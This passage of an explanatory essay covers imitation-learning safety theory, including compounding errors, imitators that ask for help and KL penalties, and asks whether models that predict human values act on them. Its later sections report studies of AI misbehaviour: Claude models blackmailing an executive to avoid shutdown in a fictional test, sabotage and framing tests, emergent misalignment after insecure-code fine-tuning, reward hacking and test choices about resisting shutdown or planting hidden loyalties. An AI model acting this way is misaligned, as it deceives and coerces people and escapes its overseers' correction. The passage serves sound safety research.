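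Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short derivation of how bad this can get. Assume that after its first mistake the imitator is completely lost and gets every later step wrong. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1), and it costs T − *t* + 1 mistakes in all. The expected number of mistakes is therefore

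Σ ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1) (T − *t* + 1), summed from *t* = 1 to T, which is at most T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 and the sum is about 4.9. If the imitator could recover after each mistake, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, or 0.1. The difference grows with the length of the task. Over 1,000 steps, an imitator that can't recover makes about 368 mistakes on average, compared with one for an imitator that can.

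Tasks usually fall between these extremes. Ross and colleagues prove that an imitator's extra cost is at most *u*Tε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over next. If the clerk can correct a misfiled record in two steps, *u* is about 2. If the model has deleted the archive, even the clerk cannot restore it, so *u* can be as large as the number of steps remaining and the bound returns to T²ε.

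In this result, ε is the error rate in the situations that the imitator itself reaches, so the imitator has to learn what to do in them. The algorithm, DAgger, lets the imitator act, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each situation that came up, and retrains the imitator on all the data so far. It beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.* In both games the imitator could crash or die any number of times. DAgger corrects mistakes after the imitator makes them, so it doesn't help if the first mistake is permanent.

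Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can question the demonstrator as it goes. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show that simple imitation does much better under assumptions that fit language models fairly well: the imitator uses log loss and the same policy at every step, and the total reward has a fixed range. With enough demonstrations, the imitator then does nearly as well as the demonstrator, however long the task is. Log loss over a whole sequence limits how much the imitator's sequences can differ from the demonstrator's, including in how often they end in disaster. In small experiments on text generation, the length of the text made little difference.

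This result also requires realizability, the assumption that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses the learner considers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens to next-token prediction without it. The paper measures error as a squared distance between distributions, which runs from 0 to 2. Suppose each sequence has 10,000 tokens and the best available model is only 0.0001 away from the true distribution of sequences. Next-token training may then return a model whose distance is on the order of 1, even though it could have chosen the better model. Better methods exist in principle, but the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can avoid the problem entirely, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

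Realizability often fails in practice. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hand gesture at a junction, which a human driver understands but a self-driving car may be unable to recognise. No amount of data will let the car copy a response to something it can't perceive. Since it must make some mistakes, it has to act in the world to find out which ones are serious. This is reasonable for a robot in a laboratory, but dangerous where a serious mistake is permanent.

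### Steering is harder than typing

All of these bounds grow at most polynomially with the length of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the growth can be exponential when actions are quantities, such as the angle of a steering wheel, instead of choices from a list. For example, an initial error of 0.001 that grows by 10% at every step exceeds 13 after 100 steps.

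The result is surprising because it holds even for systems that settle down by themselves after a disturbance. In the proof, the learner faces one of two such systems, each with its own expert, and cannot tell from the demonstrations which one it is. A response that is right for one system destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate either expert poorly. When a simulated system of this kind had a worse start, random inputs or no inputs at all did better than every trained policy.

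The proof applies only to imitators that respond smoothly to the current state, with at most some fixed noise. Policies that commit to several actions at a time or vary their randomness with the situation, both common in robotics, can avoid the problem. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially in the worst case. The result mainly concerns robots, because their actions are continuous, while a language model chooses from a list of tokens.

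### An average says little about a single disaster

A bound on the average number of mistakes allows for some mistakes, and one may be enough. Suppose the model that replaced the clerk has a 1/(*t* + 100) chance of destroying the whole archive at step *t*. The risk starts at about 1% and falls at every step. Over 9,900 steps it averages less than 1 in 2,000, and it goes on falling towards zero. But the archive survives only if the model avoids disaster at every step, and the chance of that is

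(100/101) × (101/102) × … × (9,999/10,000) = 100/10,000,

or 1%. If the risk at step *t* were instead 1/(*t* + 100)², the archive would have about a 99% chance of surviving forever. Both risks tend to zero, but only the second does so fast enough.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step and try to keep the product close to what a human mentor would achieve. They require the total shortfall to tend to zero as the planned length of the task grows, whereas standard theorems require only that the average shortfall per step tends to zero.

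They first show that, in general, an agent either keeps asking the mentor for help at a rate that never falls towards zero or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided one. The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is fatal, and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in a similar one.

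### Is value learning only asymptotically safe?

An agent is asymptotically safe if it eventually behaves safely, whatever it did earlier. In a forum post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Michael Cohen argued that it may be hard to prove anything stronger about an agent that learns values. Even if someone had worked out how an agent should learn what people want on reflection, the agent could learn almost any values, depending on what it observed. Some finite series of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, and there is a tiny but positive chance that they will flip exactly the bits needed to produce that series, so nobody can say with probability 1 that the agent will be safe for its whole lifetime.

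The agent may still be asymptotically safe, because bit flips are rare on average and a competent learner should be able to allow for them. Cohen said he was willing to accept the risk of inconvenient bit flips from cosmic rays. He was asking what guarantee short of certainty designers should aim for.

Several commenters disputed the title. One thought the post showed only that nobody had yet proved a stronger result. In their view, if an agent knows what counts as evidence about people's values, ordinary learning theory should be able to give a time by which the agent will probably be nearly as good as the best possible agent, at least in simple environments. Another pointed out that a possible event need not become likely over a long lifetime, and that the more data an agent has, the more corrupted data it would probably take to mislead it. Cohen clarified that he had meant only that the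 chance of unsafe behaviour is above zero.

The most constructive reply was about Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, in which an agent can hand any decision to an advisor. It acts alone only when it is confident the advisor might have taken the same action. If the advisor never falls into a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action, the agent does nearly as well as possible over a long enough future. This guarantee is stronger than asymptotic safety because it counts losses from early disasters. The proof assumed a finite number of states, and the commenter suggested extending it to environments where the agent can always return to a good course in reasonable time. Someone objected that such recovery is usually impossible in the real world. The commenter answered that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences.

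That answer is plausible for a clerk's everyday work, but less plausible for an agent with free access to a company's systems. The cosmic rays matter less than the dispute about them suggests, since no physical device is safe with probability 1 and people still fly in aircraft. The useful guarantee would be a low limit on the total risk, including the risk during the early period, when the agent knows least.

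### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for a world that never restarts. It has no separate training phase and starts with only a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight.

1. It updates the weight of each model according to how well the model predicted the demonstrator's past actions.
2. It keeps the most plausible models. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developer chooses.
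3. It gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

The table shows one step of the clinic example, with invented numbers and α set to 0.05. Model D drops out because its weight, 0.01, is below 0.05 times the total.

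| Model of the clerk | Weight | Keep record | Archive it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Weighted average of all four | | 0.625 | 0.319 | 0.056 |
| Lowest of A, B and C | | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

The imitator keeps the record with probability 0.5, archives it with probability 0.2, and asks the clerk with probability 0.3. If A is the true model, the clerk would keep the record 70% of the time and archive it 30% of the time. Between them, the imitator and the clerk keep it 71% of the time, archive it 29% of the time, and never delete it. An ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages the models, would delete it 5.6% of the time, although the clerk never would.

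Using the lowest estimate is safe because, as long as the true model is among those the imitator has kept, the imitator is never more likely than the clerk to choose an action without asking. As the clerk answers more questions, the plausible models' estimates converge, the lowest estimates approach the true probabilities, and the imitator asks less often.

Cohen and colleagues prove four results about this design. The chance that the true model ever drops out is at most α divided by its prior weight. The probability of asking for help tends to zero, in the sense that its cube has a finite sum over an infinite future. The imitator's choices converge on the demonstrator's. If a bad event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, and this last result holds however bad the event is.

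They also ran a toy simulation of a travel agency with three fussy clients. An employee has a sense of each client's taste in restaurants and describes it with four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. A client leaves for good once the recommendations give strong evidence that they don't match the client's tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Clients wanted a recommendation in only about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the decisions that mattered.

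The theorems guarantee much less than the simulation achieved. The simulation had about half a million models of the employee, 17 possible actions and α = 10⁻¹⁴. If the models start with equal weights, the limit on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking for help is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. An imitator could ask for help at every step for longer than the age of the universe without exceeding that limit. The bound on bad events also tightens very slowly as they become rarer under the demonstrator. If an event's probability under the demonstrator falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the bound on its probability under the imitator improves roughly eightfold at best.

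Cohen and colleagues regard two requirements as the main weaknesses. One is realizability, since any computer model of a person will differ from the person somewhere. The other is choosing a good α, which has to be well below the prior weight of the true model. The developer doesn't know that weight, but a smaller α means more requests for help. The results on bad events also assume that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. That assumption could fail if, for example, a patient would forgive a curt letter from the clerk but not the same letter from a machine.

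### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues take a different approach, partly because Bayesian reasoning over many models is hard to compute. Their agent works out what it would do by default, then looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If none is similar enough, it asks the mentor. This method assumes local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor considered right in one situation will be nearly as good in a very similar one.

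The agent's score compares its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent goes to Hell when the mentor would have gone to Heaven, it loses almost all the reward, a loss that is not counted in theorems that disregard past errors. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both tend to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no restarts. They believe this is the first such proof. Kosoy's earlier theorem also covered reward, and allowed for an agent that does better than the mentor, but it required a finite number of states.

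Both the shortfall and the number of requests grow roughly as T to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, an agent that takes a million steps would ask about 32,000 times if one feature were enough, about 530,000 times with 10 features and about 930,000 times with 100. Few real situations can be described with one feature. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large, and suggest that starting with recorded demonstrations would help a good deal.

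The agent also needs a perfect measure of similarity, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. This is hard because two records in the clinic may differ only by the word "duplicate", which decides whether deleting one of them is harmless. A good measure would place these records far apart, but a system that can do this already understands a lot about what matters. The theorem also still assumes realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class.

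### Staying close to an imitator while seeking reward

The penalty that holds a reward-trained language model near its original predictive model, or base policy, is normally a multiple of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a trained policy π and a base policy π₀,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)), summed over possible outputs *y*.

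The penalty is large when the trained policy often does what the base policy almost never does, and infinite when the trained policy does something to which the base policy gives zero probability. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. The probability of an output *y* is proportional to π₀(*y*)e^(R(*y*)/β), where π₀ is the base policy, R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

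Training therefore amplifies actions that already have some probability under the base policy. In the clinic example, the ordinary Bayesian imitator gives deletion a 5.6% chance. If the reward is 6 for freeing storage space and 0 otherwise, and β is 1, training raises that chance to about 96%. If the base policy had given deletion no chance, the probability would have stayed at zero.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that staying close to an imitator does not guarantee staying close to the person it imitates. Ordinary training keeps KL(person‖imitator) small, which mainly stops the imitator from ruling out things the person does but still lets it give some probability to things the person never does. For clerk A and the averaging imitator, this divergence is about 0.06. If a trained agent matches the imitator exactly, KL(agent‖imitator) is zero. But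 KL(agent‖clerk) is infinite, because the agent sometimes deletes records and the clerk never does.

Unprecedented situations make this worse. Suppose the clinic receives its first record written in Welsh. For every model of the clerk, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identently until a Welsh record arrives and then pursues the agent's reward by any means. Earlier data can't rule out the longer model, because the two have made the same predictions until now. A careful Bayesian imitator that prefers short programs gives the longer model less weight, but only by a factor that depends on the extra length. If the addition takes 30 bits, the factor is about a billion, and switching to the new behaviour adds about 21 nats to the agent's KL divergence, only once (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A developer who allows 0.001 nats per token will have allowed 21 nats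 after 21,000 tokens.

The figure of 30 bits is invented, but the theorem does not depend on the exact number. It shows that after any simple event that has never happened before, a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward is available at a small, fixed divergence, however safe the demonstrator is. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this number falls extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

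Their experiment tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open-weight model. One copy played a student, and the agent played a teacher that was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. Over a 256-token conversation, the agent's total divergence from Mixtral's base model was limited to either 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its allowed divergence early to establish the silence, and little to maintain it. With 10 nats, it managed this only partly.

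Ten nats corresponds to behaviour with a probability of roughly 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you". The agent had therefore probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's imitation of it. GPT-3.5 compared the transcripts and rated the base model better than the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. When the researchers made the conversations longer but kept the same limit on total divergence, silence became no rarer at 10 nats and more common at 20, even though the divergence per token fell. Developers who monitor only the divergence per token could miss this.

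The experiment involved only a handful of training runs, and silence is not a catastrophe. It also did not test whether seeking the highest reward is itself a simple behaviour in practice, which is one step of the theory. Silence was simple and earned a good reward, but that does not establish this step. But the rest of the mechanism did appear in an ordinary language model that nobody had designed to show it.

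Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks for help as the base policy. As long as the true model is among those it considers, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy close to it is at least as close to the demonstrator. In the clinic, the probability of deletion would start at zero and stay there, whatever the reward. They describe this as replacing the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody knew how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in it might miss the same possibility. They also accept that the constraint could limit how far a system can surpass people.

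Later work has tried making the reward model cautious instead. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to be pessimistic, so that an agent gains less by searching for outputs the model scores too highly. Policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one when the reward model was ordinary, but did better without the penalty when it was pessimistic. This is encouraging evidence about reward hacking, but the comparison does not test irreversible actions, and a pessimistic reward still has to be right about the actions that matter. The KL penalty remains in use, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* treats it as the standard starting point in 2026.

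### From the theorems to an agent trained on moral text

None of these theorems directly covers a model that learned from ethical text and now acts as an agent. They assume that the demonstrator acted in the environment where the imitator will act, but forum users and advice columnists judged short descriptions of what other people had done. A model can match their verdicts almost perfectly without having seen how a careful person works through ten thousand patient records. Its accuracy on a dataset like ETHICS is therefore not an estimate of 1 − ε for its actions.

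Realizability is also doubtful for such text. People who write about a family quarrel usually know far more than they write down, and their verdicts depend on that knowledge. A model that sees only the text lacks information it needs, like the car that can't recognise a hand gesture. Rohatgi and colleagues' result gives a reason to expect errors to grow over long sequences in such cases, but it concerns the distribution of whole sequences and does not show that any particular agent will do something irreversible.

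A developer might use the model's moral predictions to veto harmful actions. But if the model catches 99% of them and its errors are independent, it has only a 0.7% chance of stopping all the harmful actions of an agent that proposes 500 irreversible ones. The designs that ask for help suggest a better rule, under which the agent goes ahead with an irreversible action only if every plausible model of human judgement predicts that people would approve, and otherwise asks a person. Using several models trained on the same text would not be enough to restore the guarantee, because they may all make the same mistakes. The theorems also assume that people who are asked respond as they would have acted themselves, but someone who receives hundreds of requests a day may start approving them unread.

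Developers have more control over recoverability, the *u* in Ross and colleagues' bound. A clinic that keeps deleted records for thirty days can reverse most deletions, whether or not the model has learned anything about values. Spending limits and payment delays have a similar effect. These measures don't help once a patient has read a message or taken a drug, and in those cases it matters most that the agent asks when it should.

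## Does a model that knows human values act on them?

Suppose a clinic's manager asks the model that handles patient records whether it would be wrong to delete the only copy of a record, and the model answers yes. That night the disk fills up, and the model deletes the only copy of a record to make room. Its moral prediction was correct but had no effect on what it did.

A model predicts a value when its judgments match the ones people would give. It represents the value when its internal activity varies with how good or bad an outcome is, so that a researcher could read the evaluation from that activity without questioning the model. The value guides the model when the model acts differently because of it. In the clinic, the model would be less likely to delete a record after finding that no other copy exists, even if nobody had asked it to judge the deletion.

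Like a model, a person can know what people value without acting on those values. A swindler may predict very accurately what his victims care about and use this to rob them. Researchers at MIRI gave the example that people who learn that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to reproduction do not start to disapprove of contraceptives. Benchmarks such as ETHICS measure how well a model predicts moral judgments, so a developer cannot tell from a high score whether those values guide the model's actions.

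### The dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky

In 2023, GPT-4's good answers to moral questions started an argument about whether older warnings about AI alignment had been wrong. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) divided the alignment problem into two tasks, specifying a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would and getting an AI system to care about maximising it. Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI had treated both tasks as hard, and that GPT-4 made the first look much easier.

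He cited examples that Yudkowsky and Soares had used themselves. In a parable by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. In *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, a scene Soares had called a fairly realistic depiction of AI. GPT-4 would generally interpret both requests as the speaker meant them.

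Barnett argued that GPT-4 gives its verdicts openly, so a developer can ask it whether an outcome is good and use the answer. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or say nothing. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because it makes them hard to put into an AI's *preferences*, and an AI can predict what people value without valuing it itself. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might use them if it could be built but isn't impossible for lack of them. He also acknowledged that he had not expected anything like GPT-4.

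Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked what a developer gains by consulting a model about values when the developer could already consult a person. Another participant compared it to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The best answer was that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model inside an agent can follow the agent's reasoning and check every decision. This answer shows an advantage of using the model as a filter, but not how to make the agent aim to pass the filter instead of getting around it.

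Soares objected instead that the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain good when a powerful system optimises for them. He thought that people's answers to ethical dilemmas do not contain this information, and that ordinary people could not supply it directly either. Barnett found this standard unreasonably high, since Yudkowsky's parable seemed to ask only for the judgements an ordinary person would make.

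One commenter explained why a better understanding of the world might not make a model more likely to adopt human values as its goal. A model with a good picture of the world needs little extra information to pick out human values, but it also needs little to pick out other goals. Suppose that, given what a model knows, it takes 60 bits to specify "serve human values" and 40 bits to specify "get high ratings". If both goals earn the same reward in training, a learner that favours simple explanations will favour the second by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. If a better model needs 30 fewer bits for each, the figures fall to 30 and 10, but the factor stays the same. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which goal is simpler for a real network. The commenter thought the success of language models might be evidence that predicting text is an easy goal to specify.

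It is hard to say who has won because the two sides made few predictions that conflict. Barnett expected AI systems to distinguish valuable outcomes from others about as reliably as people do, and said he might bet against anyone who disagreed. He has largely been right on common verdicts in English. But Yudkowsky had never predicted that sufficiently advanced systems would fail at this. When Barnett pressed for something that models would fail to do, Soares suggested training one only on data up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the models foreseeable at the time to come up with anything like Coherent Extrapolated Volition. Soares acknowledged that this was only tangentially a test of the ability in question, and it would test a model's ideas rather than its conduct.

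Barnett does have a good point about timing. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to handle language so well so early. If models understand values before they are dangerous, developers can use that understanding while they are still working out how to train safer models.

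A year later, Barnett restated his claim in terms of behaviour. Language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, whereas older thought experiments had imagined systems that would follow a flawed goal to the letter. One participant who sided with Yudkowsky agreed that current models do, in some sense, care about people's preferences, and said the problem was to make powerful systems care *robustly*, even when they optimise much harder. Another asked the sceptics how they knew that GPT-4 only predicts preferences and doesn't have any. Experiments can help with both points, which rereading old essays can't settle.

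### A direction for well-being

In the winter before GPT-4's release, Pedro Freire, advised by Hendrycks and Scott Emmons, looked for signs that language models represent human well-being without special training. He used pairs of scenarios from the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and one whose bristles hurt the gums.

A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. One of the models, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, produces 1,536 numbers. Principal component analysis finds the direction *w* along which the embeddings *x* vary most, and the score of a text is its position along that direction, *w* · *x*. The method uses human verdicts only to determine which end of the direction is the pleasant one.

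When both scenarios appeared in one prompt, this single direction identified the more pleasant one 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model saw the scenarios separately, the best result was 68.4%. BERT-large reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the full set of about 14,000 labelled pairs.

The prompts may account for some of this. One of them stated that the first scenario "is more pleasant than" the other, which is an obvious reason for the embeddings to differ in pleasantness. The choice of prompt substantially affected accuracy, and a prompt that helped one model could hurt another. Larger models were not always more accurate.

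A critic on LessWrong compared the result to finding a direction for how much something resembles a chair. The critic argued that models represent many concepts, so pleasantness should be expected among them, and that pleasantness is only a small part of what people value. The researchers replied that they wanted to know how robust this knowledge is, and whether it could ever be robust enough to optimise for.

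The critic is right that the experiment provides little evidence about motivation, because an embedding model takes no actions for the direction to guide. A better test would be to alter the direction inside an agent while it is choosing and check whether its choice changes.

### What models learn from text about AI

Researchers can also test what guides a model by changing its training text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The training data differed mainly in how much of it was about AI and whether the AI behaved well. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved well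 for one model and badly for the other.

They then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The bad option, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would help with a wide range of goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not those in questions drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option, in percent.

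| Training text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51 | 40 |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9 | 6 |

All four models were trained on largely the same human writing about honesty, loyalty and betrayal, yet their rates on the article questions ranged from 9% to 51%. So what they learned about human values was not enough to determine their choices.

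This makes sense for systems trained to imitate text. Tice and colleagues designed the questions to measure how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave. When a base model's predictions are carried out as actions, predicting what an AI assistant would do amounts to doing it. Predicting what people consider right is a different task, so a model could learn human morality very well from novels and advice columns while also learning from science fiction that machines ignore it.

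The difference persisted when the researchers gave all four models the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option on 34% of the article questions, and the model trained on examples of good behaviour did so on 9%. Training on the extra documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points.

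The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions. Tice and colleagues note that they could not have carried out the plans described, so the results concern what a model tends to choose, not what it would do with tools and time.

### Teaching a model to give advice

Anthropic's researchers found a similar problem in models that could act. In one fictional test, an AI agent with access to a firm's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail. In a typical transcript, the model recognised in its reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and called this an ethical grey area, but went ahead because a shutdown would prevent it from pursuing the goal in its instructions.

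In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. They think the model, in an unfamiliar setting, fell back on what its pretraining text suggested an AI would do in such a story. One piece of evidence is that a Claude model misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

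Researchers tried several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research and frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 | 15 |
| The same, with better reasoning about its values | about 30 | 3 |
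| More examples of that kind | 85 | 1 |
| An AI advises people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The researchers first used plain imitation learning on examples very close to the test, and it helped surprisingly little. To get better examples, they told Claude to think carefully about matters such as honesty and human oversight while it wrote its responses, then removed those instructions before training on the responses. The AI refused to misbehave in both sets of examples, so the improvement with the second set must have come largely from the reasons it gave.

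The training on advice is the most interesting case for value learning. In these conversations, a *user* is tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight to achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant discusses what the user should do. The assistant faces no temptation and uses no tools. Training the model to judge other people's choices also changed how it acted, with far less data than training it on temptations of its own. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

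Training directly on the blackmail test helped less in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received some of this training, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But a developer who looked only at that test would have missed that, in situations far from its training, the model misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which received none.

These results weaken the objection that a system trained on moral judgements learns only how to judge. They give less support to the idea that ordinary human text will be enough. Claude wrote the advice used for training, then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution while looking at the relevant part of the document. Training on the unrevised advice, which was presumably reasonable by most people's standards, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 19%.

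The method also bears on the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky. Anthropic used one model's understanding of its values to produce data that made another model behave better. This is a practical use for the kind of accurate moral judgement Barnett had in mind, but it does not show that the method would work on a superintelligence, which was Yudkowsky's concern.

Training on documents that contained no conversations also worked. The researchers trained a base model on descriptions of the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems, many of them about ordinary situations such as a difficult discussion. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefit of training on documents about the constitution persisted after reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment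 fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

A sceptic suggested that the advice had merely made Claude more likely to treat the scenario as a test than as role-play. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have been in their pretraining data, but a model might still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test. The broader assessment was also a test, so it does not exclude this either. Kutasov and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover.

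### Training that spreads in the wrong direction

If a little moral advice can improve a model's conduct well beyond the situations discussed, a little bad training may worsen it in the same way. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned well-behaved models on replies containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also responded in toxic ways to ordinary requests unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

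Secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code that the researchers presented as educational. The educational examples are the more informative comparison because they also contained security flaws, but the apparent reason for writing them was different. As in Anthropic's experiments, the models seem to have generalised more from the kind of character that would act this way than from the act itself.

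Training on flawed code probably left the models able to predict what people think of cruelty, but made those judgments influence their replies less. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining a model on text about well-behaved AI systems did not protect it against emergent misalignment.

More recent experience at Anthropic is also discouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and organisations, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. His assessment came seven months after *Teaching Claude Why* and draws on more capable models, so it deserves more weight as a description of current systems. It is consistent with the earlier work, in which Kutasov and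 colleagues found that some training generalises badly and warned that their better methods might stop working as models improve.

Lindsey's team studies the internal workings of models partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing down its reasoning. The earlier blackmail transcripts at least showed that the model had noticed the moral problem. If a model resorted to blackmail without writing down its reasoning, researchers might be unable to tell whether it had overlooked the problem or disregarded it.

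### Stated values and actual choices

A model's answers about its own values can mislead, although asking is the easiest way to find out what those values are. After training models on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues asked them "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The answers differed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the models had not fully taken on the character they could describe.

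Among the experimental models, those that could recall more of the constitution also tended to commit less blackmail. But reinforcement learning improved the models' recall without improving their answers to open-ended questions about values, and the researchers do not fully understand why.

Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from many choices instead of asking for its opinions. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and fitted a utility function to the answers, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had done with people's comparisons of scenarios. A single utility function fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. No developer would have chosen some of the preferences, such as valuing people's lives differently depending on their country. This suggests that models develop fairly coherent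 preferences as they get larger, rather than merely reproducing whichever opinion the prompt calls for.

Critics reply that such measurements are unstable. A model that must pick one of two outcomes will do so even if it has no preference, and a change as small as the one Oh and Demberg made to the labels can affect its choice. Averaging over different orders and labels reduces this problem, and a consistent pattern over thousands of comparisons is unlikely to be pure noise. But the pattern may depend on how the question is asked, and disappear when the model can answer that the two lives matter equally.

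Even a stable pattern would consist of answers to hypothetical questions. To find out whether an agent values lives unequally, a researcher would have to give it a task, such as allocating ambulances, in which the agent can see each patient's nationality but nobody asks about it.

### Imitation as a starting point

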